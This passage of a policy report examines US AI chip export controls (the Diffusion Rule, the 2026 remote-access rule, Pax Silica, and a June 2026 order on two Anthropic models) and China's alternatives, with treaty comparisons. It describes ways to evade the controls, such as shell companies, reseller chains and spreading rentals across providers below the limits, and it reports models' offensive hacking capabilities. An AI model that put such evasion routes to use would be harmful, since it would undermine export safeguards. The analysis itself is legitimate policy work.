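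### Three groups of countries

The top group faced no restrictions. Besides the United States, it included Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven countries in western and northern Europe. The White House said these 18 allies had "robust technology protection regimes" and technology sectors that fitted American security and foreign policy interests. All the governments that control the main steps in making AI chips were in this group.

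The bottom group could buy almost nothing, as was already true for most of its members. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the group as Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

Every other country, including Poland, India, Israel and Brazil, was in the middle group. BIS gave each of them a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The quota was therefore enough for about 50,000 H100s.

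The quota ran through 2027. It would have been plenty for most countries, since most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, but it was very small for a country planning to train frontier models. By May 2026 the largest single data centre had about fifteen times as much computing power as the quota allowed.

### Larger allowances and their conditions

Several kinds of buyer could get chips outside the basic quota.

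| Buyer | Limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer in a middle-group country | About 1,700 chips a year for each company | None |
| All ordinary buyers in that country together | About 50,000 chips through 2027 | None beyond the usual export rules |
| The same buyers, if their government signs an agreement with the United States | About 100,000 chips | Government aligns its export controls, clean energy and technology security with US policy |
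| Approved company based in a middle-group country | About 320,000 chips over two years | Security and human rights commitments |
| Approved company based in the United States or an exempt ally | 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-group country | Security commitments, and no more than 25% outside the top group |

Approved companies had to protect their data centres against physical theft and hacking, and follow extensive reporting rules. Those based in middle-group countries also had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. Their purchases did not count towards their country's quota, but BIS barred them from building the largest data centres, under a size limit that it planned to raise each year.

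American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. A company with 2 million chips, for example, would have needed to keep at least 1 million there. It could have put up to 500,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 140,000 in any one of them. That 140,000 limit was almost three times the quota that the host country's ordinary buyers had to share, so the rule pushed those countries towards renting compute from American companies instead of owning it.

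One buyer could have evaded the limit on the small-order allowance by setting up many companies. Thirty shell companies buying 1,700 chips each would have obtained 51,000 in a year, more than the national quota. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) suggested cutting the allowance to about 300 chips at first.

### How the ranking differed from a treaty

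The Diffusion Rule had some features of a members-only rule. It shut out one group of countries and tried to stop others from supplying them. It exempted small orders, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts weak mixtures. It also doubled the quotas of governments that accepted obligations. The approvals for companies resembled a treaty's bargain even more closely, since any company based outside the bottom group could apply, and a company that met the security requirements could buy far more.

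Under the Diffusion Rule, no country could join the top group by accepting a set of obligations. A state can join the Chemical Weapons Convention by its own decision, but Israel could have passed any export control or AI safety law and still stayed in the middle group until BIS decided otherwise. The rule did not mention the possibility of moving up, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in its May 2025 article. No joint body reviewed the ranking or heard appeals. A foreign government that disagreed could lobby Washington or send BIS a public comment, as any company could.

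The same article recommended telling countries that they could move up, but not which reforms they would need, so that Washington would keep its bargaining leverage. This is sensible advice for one government negotiating on its own behalf, but countries have less incentive to reform when they don't know what is required.

The top group also had few obligations. Its members did not have to limit AI development or admit inspectors. The rule mainly governed where the largest clusters of chips were and who controlled them, on the assumption that these clusters were safer in the United States and allied countries. An agreement to make frontier AI safer would have to place its heaviest duties on these countries, because they have most of the chips.

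### Objections from allies and chip companies

The ranking put ten European Union members in the top group and 17 in the middle one. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission objected in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, arguing that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk". Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the limits would derail plans to train models on European supercomputers.

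Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the EU's single market into tiers, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Goods normally move freely within that market, but US controls also cover re-exports. A company moving its chips from a data centre in Germany to one in Poland could therefore have needed US permission.

The 17 governments also had to guess why the US had ranked them lower. DIGITIMES reported two theories, neither of which fits Portugal very well: some of the countries' leaders were too friendly to Russia, or the countries' locations would suit smugglers.

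India and Israel also complained about their place in the middle group, which included 19 of NATO's 32 members. These countries objected that the United States had treated friendly countries as suspects, but they could not argue, as Iran does about chemicals, that the controls broke a promise made to them in a treaty on the same goods.

Nvidia and Oracle, which stood to lose sales, objected to the rule. Nvidia called it "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*, and Oracle described it as the most destructive rule ever to hit the American technology industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association also protested. Nvidia and Oracle also argued that buyers facing quotas and paperwork would turn to Chinese suppliers. Harithas (2025), in a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expected middle-group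 countries to try to join the top group first. If that failed, they could move closer to China or form a bloc of their own.

### The case for the rule

Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, defended the chip controls as a way to stop China from building models that could threaten the United States and its allies. The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025) reports that he was especially worried about military uses such as targeting and logistics. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead with the rule. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump adviser, praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*.

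Officials responded to concerns about losing customers to China by saying that Chinese companies could not yet meet demand at home and so would not export many advanced chips. This was a reasonable answer in January 2025, but it weakens as Chinese production grows. The Carnegie Endowment also noted that the limits mattered mainly to the few countries able to build major AI data centres. That reduces the practical harm but doesn't address governments' objections to their rank.

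### Four months in force, eighteen in limbo

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also found it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement.

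A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

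The US ended the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release, so a government that had changed its export laws in early 2025 to earn a larger quota would have gained nothing. States can leave treaties too, but a state leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention must give 90 days' notice and state its reasons, and the other parties remain bound to one another.

### New licences and government deals

The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule deals mainly with remote access, but it also reclassifies some countries. It requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule also restores the older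 licence requirements for the Middle East and Central Asia. The United States therefore still ranks countries by its own judgement, though it no longer sets national quotas.

The Carnegie Endowment had predicted something like this in May 2025, warning that controls aimed at one smuggling route would push smugglers to another, perhaps in Latin America, and force BIS to keep adding countries.

Between the two rules, Washington relied more on deals with individual governments, such as its AI Acceleration Partnership with the United Arab Emirates. Draft rules reported in March 2026 would have required such deals for large chip purchases generally. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was preparing new rules but denied that it was reviving the Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule had never required anyone to invest in American AI infrastructure, as Tom's Hardware noted in *US Commerce Department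 confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

Separate deals let each side bargain over what it cares about most, but they take a long time, as the G42 case showed. The Biden administration never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that the State and Commerce Departments had enough staff to negotiate dozens of deals at once, and feared they would trade chips for minor concessions, such as larger purchases of American soybeans.

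The soybean example shows why bilateral deals are a poor substitute for a treaty rule. Two countries with equally secure data centres could get different terms because one had more to offer on trade, and neither would have to do anything about AI safety.

A US programme to promote AI exports gives officials similar discretion. Groups of companies propose a package of technology and the countries they want to sell it to, and officials judge whether the sale serves the national interest. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* criticises the programme for having no stated criteria and no list of priority countries.

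### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a grouping that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. By its second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. All five main chip-supplying governments take part, so it already includes the suppliers that a members-only chip rule would need.

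Pax Silica has no such rule. Bean, who supports the initiative, acknowledges the criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States, and finds "few tangible outcomes to date". At the June summit, 35 governments signed a declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said its message was that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

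Members get some practical benefits. For example, the Pax Pass project will give pre-approved AI cargo faster handling through Panama. This speeds up delivery of goods that a buyer is already allowed to import, but does not entitle anyone to buy them.

The November 2026 rule shows that membership of Pax Silica neither secures access to American chips nor is necessary for it. Singapore was a member in June, but five months later BIS required licences for advanced chips going there. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates, another member, also need licences. Canada is not a member, and the rule did not restore or add licence requirements for it.

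Members also do not appear to owe any enforceable duty in return. Some may have made firmer commitments to the United States in separate agreements, but they would not owe those to the group.

### What allied governments can restrict

A members-only rule would need every major supplier to refuse sales to non-members, and most of these suppliers have narrower legal powers than the United States. Allen and Goldston compared the laws of the main US allies in 2025.

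Countries usually coordinate controls on dual-use technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier group for conventional arms and related goods. It's badly suited to AI chips because adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. Its founding document also rules out measures directed against any particular state or group of states.

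Allied governments can act outside Wassenaar by putting goods on their own control lists. Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation lets each member state require licences for unlisted goods on grounds of public security or human rights, although the EU cannot impose such controls on chips. The Netherlands used Article 9 in June 2023 to control chipmaking machines. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment that year under a 1949 trade law.

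Their other powers are weaker:

- The EU and its members have no equivalent of the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, so they have to use sanctions instead.
- Japan has a list of restricted buyers, but it covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
- With the partial exception of Taiwan, no ally has controls on advanced chips that apply to the whole of China.
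- No ally has a real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

The last gap can defeat a control completely. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and some other chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where Japan's licensing did not apply. A members-only chip rule would have the same gap if a company from a member state could legally make chips in a non-member state.

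Existing list-based powers would probably be enough for a simple version of the rule. A government could require a licence for all exports of AI chips and then refuse licences for exports to non-members, as the United States does with Schedule 2 chemicals. A blanket ban that named non-members would be harder to fit into these laws, and some governments might need new legislation. Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention were slow to pass theirs.

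Political will matters as much as legal power. The Netherlands and Japan announced their chipmaking controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

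The United States can cover some of these gaps alone. Its foreign direct product rule applies to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it repealed the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The United States has also used this power to press allies to adopt similar controls. In December 2024 it extended its controls to advanced memory chips sold from South Korea, which could be exempted if it adopted equivalent rules. If an AI agreement depended on the same power to enforce its trade rule, the United States would still decide who could buy.

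## US limits on cloud and model access in 2026

In November 2026, BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule with a new rule that mostly concerned renting AI chips. The United States had barred Chinese companies from buying the most powerful AI chips since 2022, but had let them rent the same chips in other countries. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had also restricted who could use two AI models made by the US company Anthropic. Both measures were meant to keep outsiders from using a service, and a members-only AI agreement would have to do the same if it covered remote access.

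### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export controls apply when goods, software or technology leave the United States or move between foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia receives none of these. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the company sends them data and instructions over a network and gets results back.

BIS adopted this reading in a January 2009 advisory opinion that put cloud computing services outside its regulations, and it confirmed the reading in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that BIS found no export even when foreign customers used software on an American server, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

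These opinions mattered little until the United States began restricting computing power itself. They then left an obvious way around the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

BIS had already restricted Chinese companies' ownership of chips abroad. In November 2023 it began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. This requirement later became part of the Diffusion Rule, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies could not be sure the requirement still applied (Hogan Lovells, 2026). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to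 own chips in Malaysia, but not to rent them from a Malaysian owner.

In January 2026 BIS set terms for licensing some AI chips for export to China itself, so US policy was not becoming uniformly stricter. According to the Federal Register (2026), a seller could ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to US customers for domestic use. Buyers also had to screen their own customers and block remote access by unauthorised users.

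### What the November rule requires

The new rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts the supply of chips to certain data centres and still does not treat every rental of computing power as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The bureau reviews licence applications case by case.

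Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. The rule covers both direct and indirect access. Morrison Foerster points out that it also applies to chips in foreign-made servers, however small the American share of the finished product.

A provider cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. The rule combines the TPP of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work over a network as a single system. If one Chinese customer has 500 H100s at each of two sites, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 15.8 million and the rule applies.

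A data centre can also come under the rule years after it bought its chips. If it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. The Chemical Weapons Convention also addresses what happens after delivery, but it relies on a promise made beforehand in an end-use certificate.

Data centres that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can use the supply of new chips to control how a foreign company rents out its old ones. The threat is more serious for operators that have to buy each new generation to stay competitive than for those content with the chips they have.

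The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, because BIS considers them a smaller security threat. But a chip used to rank videos can later help train a language model, so a provider relying on this exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

### How many chips the threshold allows

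TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold of 12,000,000 equals the combined TPP of about 758 H100s.

The table repeats the calculation for two chips from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. The speeds are approximate and come from Nvidia's published specifications. They exclude the higher figures Nvidia quotes for calculations that skip zeros.

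| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The B300's higher TPP comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running finished models. With 8-bit numbers it is about as fast as a B200. A customer limited to 200 B300s would therefore have about 60 per cent of the 8-bit computing power of a customer limited to 334 B200s, although the two count the same under the rule. Developers often train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the limit on training can get tighter as chipmakers concentrate on 4-bit speed.

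All these quantities are small by current standards. The threshold is about 1.5 per cent of the quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given each middle-group country and less than half of what that rule would have let one small buyer import in a year.

At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would need about 21 years to perform the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" in models trained with more than that. Adapting an existing model, or running one for paying users, takes much less computation. The 758-H100 threshold therefore rules out training a frontier model at one provider but allows much other AI work.

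### Headquarters or territory

The November rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions depend on where the chemical goes. The convention's parties define an export as physical movement from one state's territory to another's. Because Egypt is not a party, a German-owned factory there cannot buy thiodiglycol from Germany, but an Egyptian-owned factory in Spain can.

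An AI agreement would have to choose between these tests for companies that operate in both member and non-member states.

| Customer for rented compute | If the rule looks at where the customer operates | If the rule looks at where its parent is based |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member company at home | No access | No access |
| Non-member company's subsidiary in a member state | Access | No access |
| Member company's branch in a non-member state | No access | Access |
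| Company that has moved from a non-member to a member state | Access | Access |

For the chips themselves, territory seems a better test than the owner's nationality. Inspectors need permission to enter a data centre from the state where it is located, and that state can seize the chips or cut off the power whoever owns them. If a company from a member state installed chips in a non-member state, they would be out of the inspectors' reach, so the company should not be exempt because of its nationality.

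Rented compute is different because the customer takes away a file. If a subsidiary in a member state trains a model and sends it to its parent company in a non-member state, the chips stay under inspection, but the non-member still gets what the rule was meant to deny it. A treaty would therefore need to take into account who controls the customer. The location of a company's headquarters is a convenient sign of control, but a company can move its headquarters while its engineers and main investors stay where they are.

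The headquarters test also makes the charge of discrimination harder to answer. A subsidiary in a member state obeys that state's laws and may accept the same inspections as its competitors, yet it would lose access because its parent is headquartered in a non-member state. A compromise would admit such subsidiaries if they kept their trained models in member states under inspection. Inspectors would then have to ensure that nobody copied the models, which is much harder than counting chips.

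### Checking customers who use subsidiaries and resellers

A Chinese company could order through intermediaries by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, which buys computing time from a reseller in Malaysia, which rents the chips from a data centre in Thailand. The data centre's operator would deal directly only with the Malaysian reseller. BIS still expects the operator to look further, because the rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries.

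Ansari describes a version of banks' "know your customer" rules for compute, in which cloud providers verify a customer's real owners, key staff and intended use of the chips. He considers this straightforward for a single provider. Resellers would have to run the same checks or name their customers, much as the OPCW's 1998 decision made chemical traders name the actual end-users. A data centre could refuse to deal with resellers that did neither.

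According to Ansari, the bigger weakness is that a customer can divide its work among several providers or countries. Five unconnected companies could each rent 700 H100s to the same customer. None would reach the threshold, but the customer would have 3,500 chips and more than four times the permitted computing power. The customer could easily run copies of a finished model on them, but training a single large model across the five companies would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

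Only someone who can see all five contracts can add them up. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count the chip-hours each customer uses, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a limit. A treaty body could collect these counts from every member state and combine them by parent company. This would work better than the OPCW's comparison of imports and exports in one respect, because the provider keeps the chips and records their use. Cloud companies would probably object to handing over their customer lists, and the totals would still miss providers outside the agreement.

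Providers can also partly infer what a customer is doing. Ansari reports that software analysing data such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it is less accurate when customers spread training over several providers.

### New licences and the reaction to them

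A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. One case behind the concern about diversion is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

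The exemption for American-owned buyers applies only if the supplier files monthly reports. With those reports, an American-owned data centre in Malaysia can get chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned one has to apply. For rentals, BIS uses the location of a company's headquarters to exclude companies, but in these five countries it uses it to give American companies an advantage. That advantage is hard to defend on safety grounds unless American owners are better at preventing diversion, and a treaty with the same exemption would struggle to attract countries that want their own cloud companies.

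The rule also puts pressure on governments. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may take measures including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse status in the US export control system. These penalties resemble a treaty's trade restrictions, except that one government decides which countries have failed and the rule does not define how much evasion a country must prevent.

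Public statements from the five governments are harder to find than reactions from industry, lawyers and analysts. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the chip research firm's findings, reports that the firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm also expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and use chips abroad mainly to run them. If so, the rule would move their training to China without cutting them off from foreign compute, though they would need enough good chips there.

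Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider challenging the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites before public comments close on 19 January 2027. They also call some of the agency's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". This matters to data centres that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, because they could now face accusations over business they thought was legal.

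The rule's authorship also drew comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's outlet, The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". For a foreign government hoping to negotiate access, this is one more sign that the licensing agency may not be making the decisions.

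### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest and most capable models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says the order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. US export law has long treated some transfers of technology to foreigners inside the country as exports, but applying this idea to a service with a huge number of users was new.

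The government was apparently worried about hacking. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model could independently find critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this kind of ability reportedly led to the order.

Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order had not required a general shutdown. But shutting down completely was the safest way to comply, because failing to block any foreign user could have been a violation, while blocking Americans by mistake broke no export rule.

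Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), saw an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

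Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no contractual right to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, concluded that a producing state can withdraw access to frontier models "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances". They cite a Mayer Brown legal update whose title refers to releases that the Commerce Department authorised to specific trusted partners. Some exceptions therefore existed, but the department chose who received them.

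The department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The shutdown had lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic had worked with regulators on its safety systems and added a classifier, a program that screens use of the model, to block attempts to exploit software flaws, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

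### Excluding outsiders from a service

Anthropic's difficulty came partly from using nationality as the test. An account may show an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. Judging by location would misclassify a French engineer in California as American and an American tourist in Paris as foreign. A treaty could avoid much of this problem by using the country where the organisation paying for the account is based. That test would not cover individual subscribers, and people in non-member states could still disguise their location or use someone else's account.

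Rented compute is easier to police than model access because few customers want hundreds of advanced chips at once. A cloud provider can ask each of them for ownership records before signing a contract. The November rule gave existing services 90 days to get licences, while the June order applied immediately to a service with far more users. If an AI agreement restricted services, large rentals would be more practical to start with. Any rule on model access would need to give companies time to build the checks before it took effect.

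Unlike a non-party trade rule, the June case also gave foreign governments no inducement to join an agreement or accept inspections, since neither step could restore general access. A change to the product ended the restriction. The classifier addressed the dangerous use directly, whatever the user's nationality. For a danger such as hacking, such a safeguard may be better than excluding whole countries, if users cannot bypass it.

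The episode made a promise of continued access more valuable to governments that depend on foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these governments negotiate access guarantees. A treaty could offer its members such a guarantee, with notice and a hearing before any cut-off. The United States would have to give up some freedom to act quickly against a new danger. After June, other governments might reasonably doubt that it would keep such a promise in an emergency.

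They also recommend keeping models with downloadable weights as a fallback, since no government can switch off a copy that a user already has. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released such a model, Kimi K3. In a British and American government test on a simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards turned off. A country excluded from the American services would have had a weaker but still capable model for this kind of work.

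## China's alternatives to restricted chips

How much a country would lose by staying outside a members-only chip agreement depends on what it can get elsewhere. China has better alternatives than any other outsider. It makes its own AI chips, smugglers bring in foreign ones, and its developers release strong models that anyone can download. China still has far less computing power than the United States. But in 2026 the Chinese government held back most of the American chips that its companies had permission to buy, which suggests that the shortage gives suppliers less bargaining power than its size implies.

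### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider, with about 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

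Huawei's manufacturers are limited in both lithography and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. SMIC, which prints the circuits, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the year's total will use a slower kind of memory.

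For now, memory supply limits Huawei's output of AI chips more than processor manufacturing does. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity, but those dies are of little use without memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

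The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes an even larger gap. It argues that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from the 2026 level would give Huawei nearly four times what Nvidia makes this year, so the Council presumably started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's production.

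Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in running finished models. The speed at which a chip generates text is often limited by how fast it can read its memory rather than how fast it can calculate. Assuming prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's best Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI finds that both offer the same memory speed per dollar. Training models on Huawei's chips is harder. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are starting to power some training runs.

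### Smuggled chips

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because Epoch AI inferred most of the total from a few known cases.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. It added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total, assuming that about a quarter of diversion becomes public. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. This rough agreement makes the figure more credible, though both methods rely on some of the same reporting.

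A few large cases account for most of the known diversion. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed much of it on to China. Shipping records capture far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

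Mismatches in national trade data are another possible sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The OPCW compares trade records for chemicals in the same way, and most of the mismatches turn out to be clerical errors. A gap of more than $3 billion in a good under export control is harder to explain as clerical error, but it doesn't prove smuggling by itself.

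The smuggling figures are evidence of an enforcement problem for a members-only agreement more than of Chinese self-sufficiency. Every smuggled Nvidia chip came from a supplier that would be inside the agreement. Tighter checks by members would reduce this supply but not Huawei's output.

### Licensed sales that China held back

The United States has twice let Nvidia sell previously restricted chips to China, and both times the Chinese government limited purchases. The first chip was the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring licences in April 2025. The United States allowed sales again that July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

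The second was the H200, an improved H100 with more memory. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales, and BIS set the terms in January 2026. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100, so that many chips would have provided more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year.

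Nvidia had not sold any H200 chips to China by 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). No buyer could meet both governments' conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* explains that US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations overseas.

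Hong Kong offered a partial workaround because it is part of China but outside the mainland's customs border. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Chinese regulators let companies install the chips there. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, a tenth of what the United States had cleared each to buy. Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But in November around 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import to the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them, but did not say why or for how long.

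The stored chips equal about two-thirds of Huawei's production for 2026. Chinese companies wanted them, but their government chose to protect the market for domestic chips. This is the best available evidence of how China might respond to an offer of chips in return for joining an agreement, though this offer was poor because the H200 was already an old design and the United States could have withdrawn the licences at any time. A treaty that guaranteed supplies of current chips would offer more, but the Chinese government might still worry about dependence.

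### How far China trails the United States

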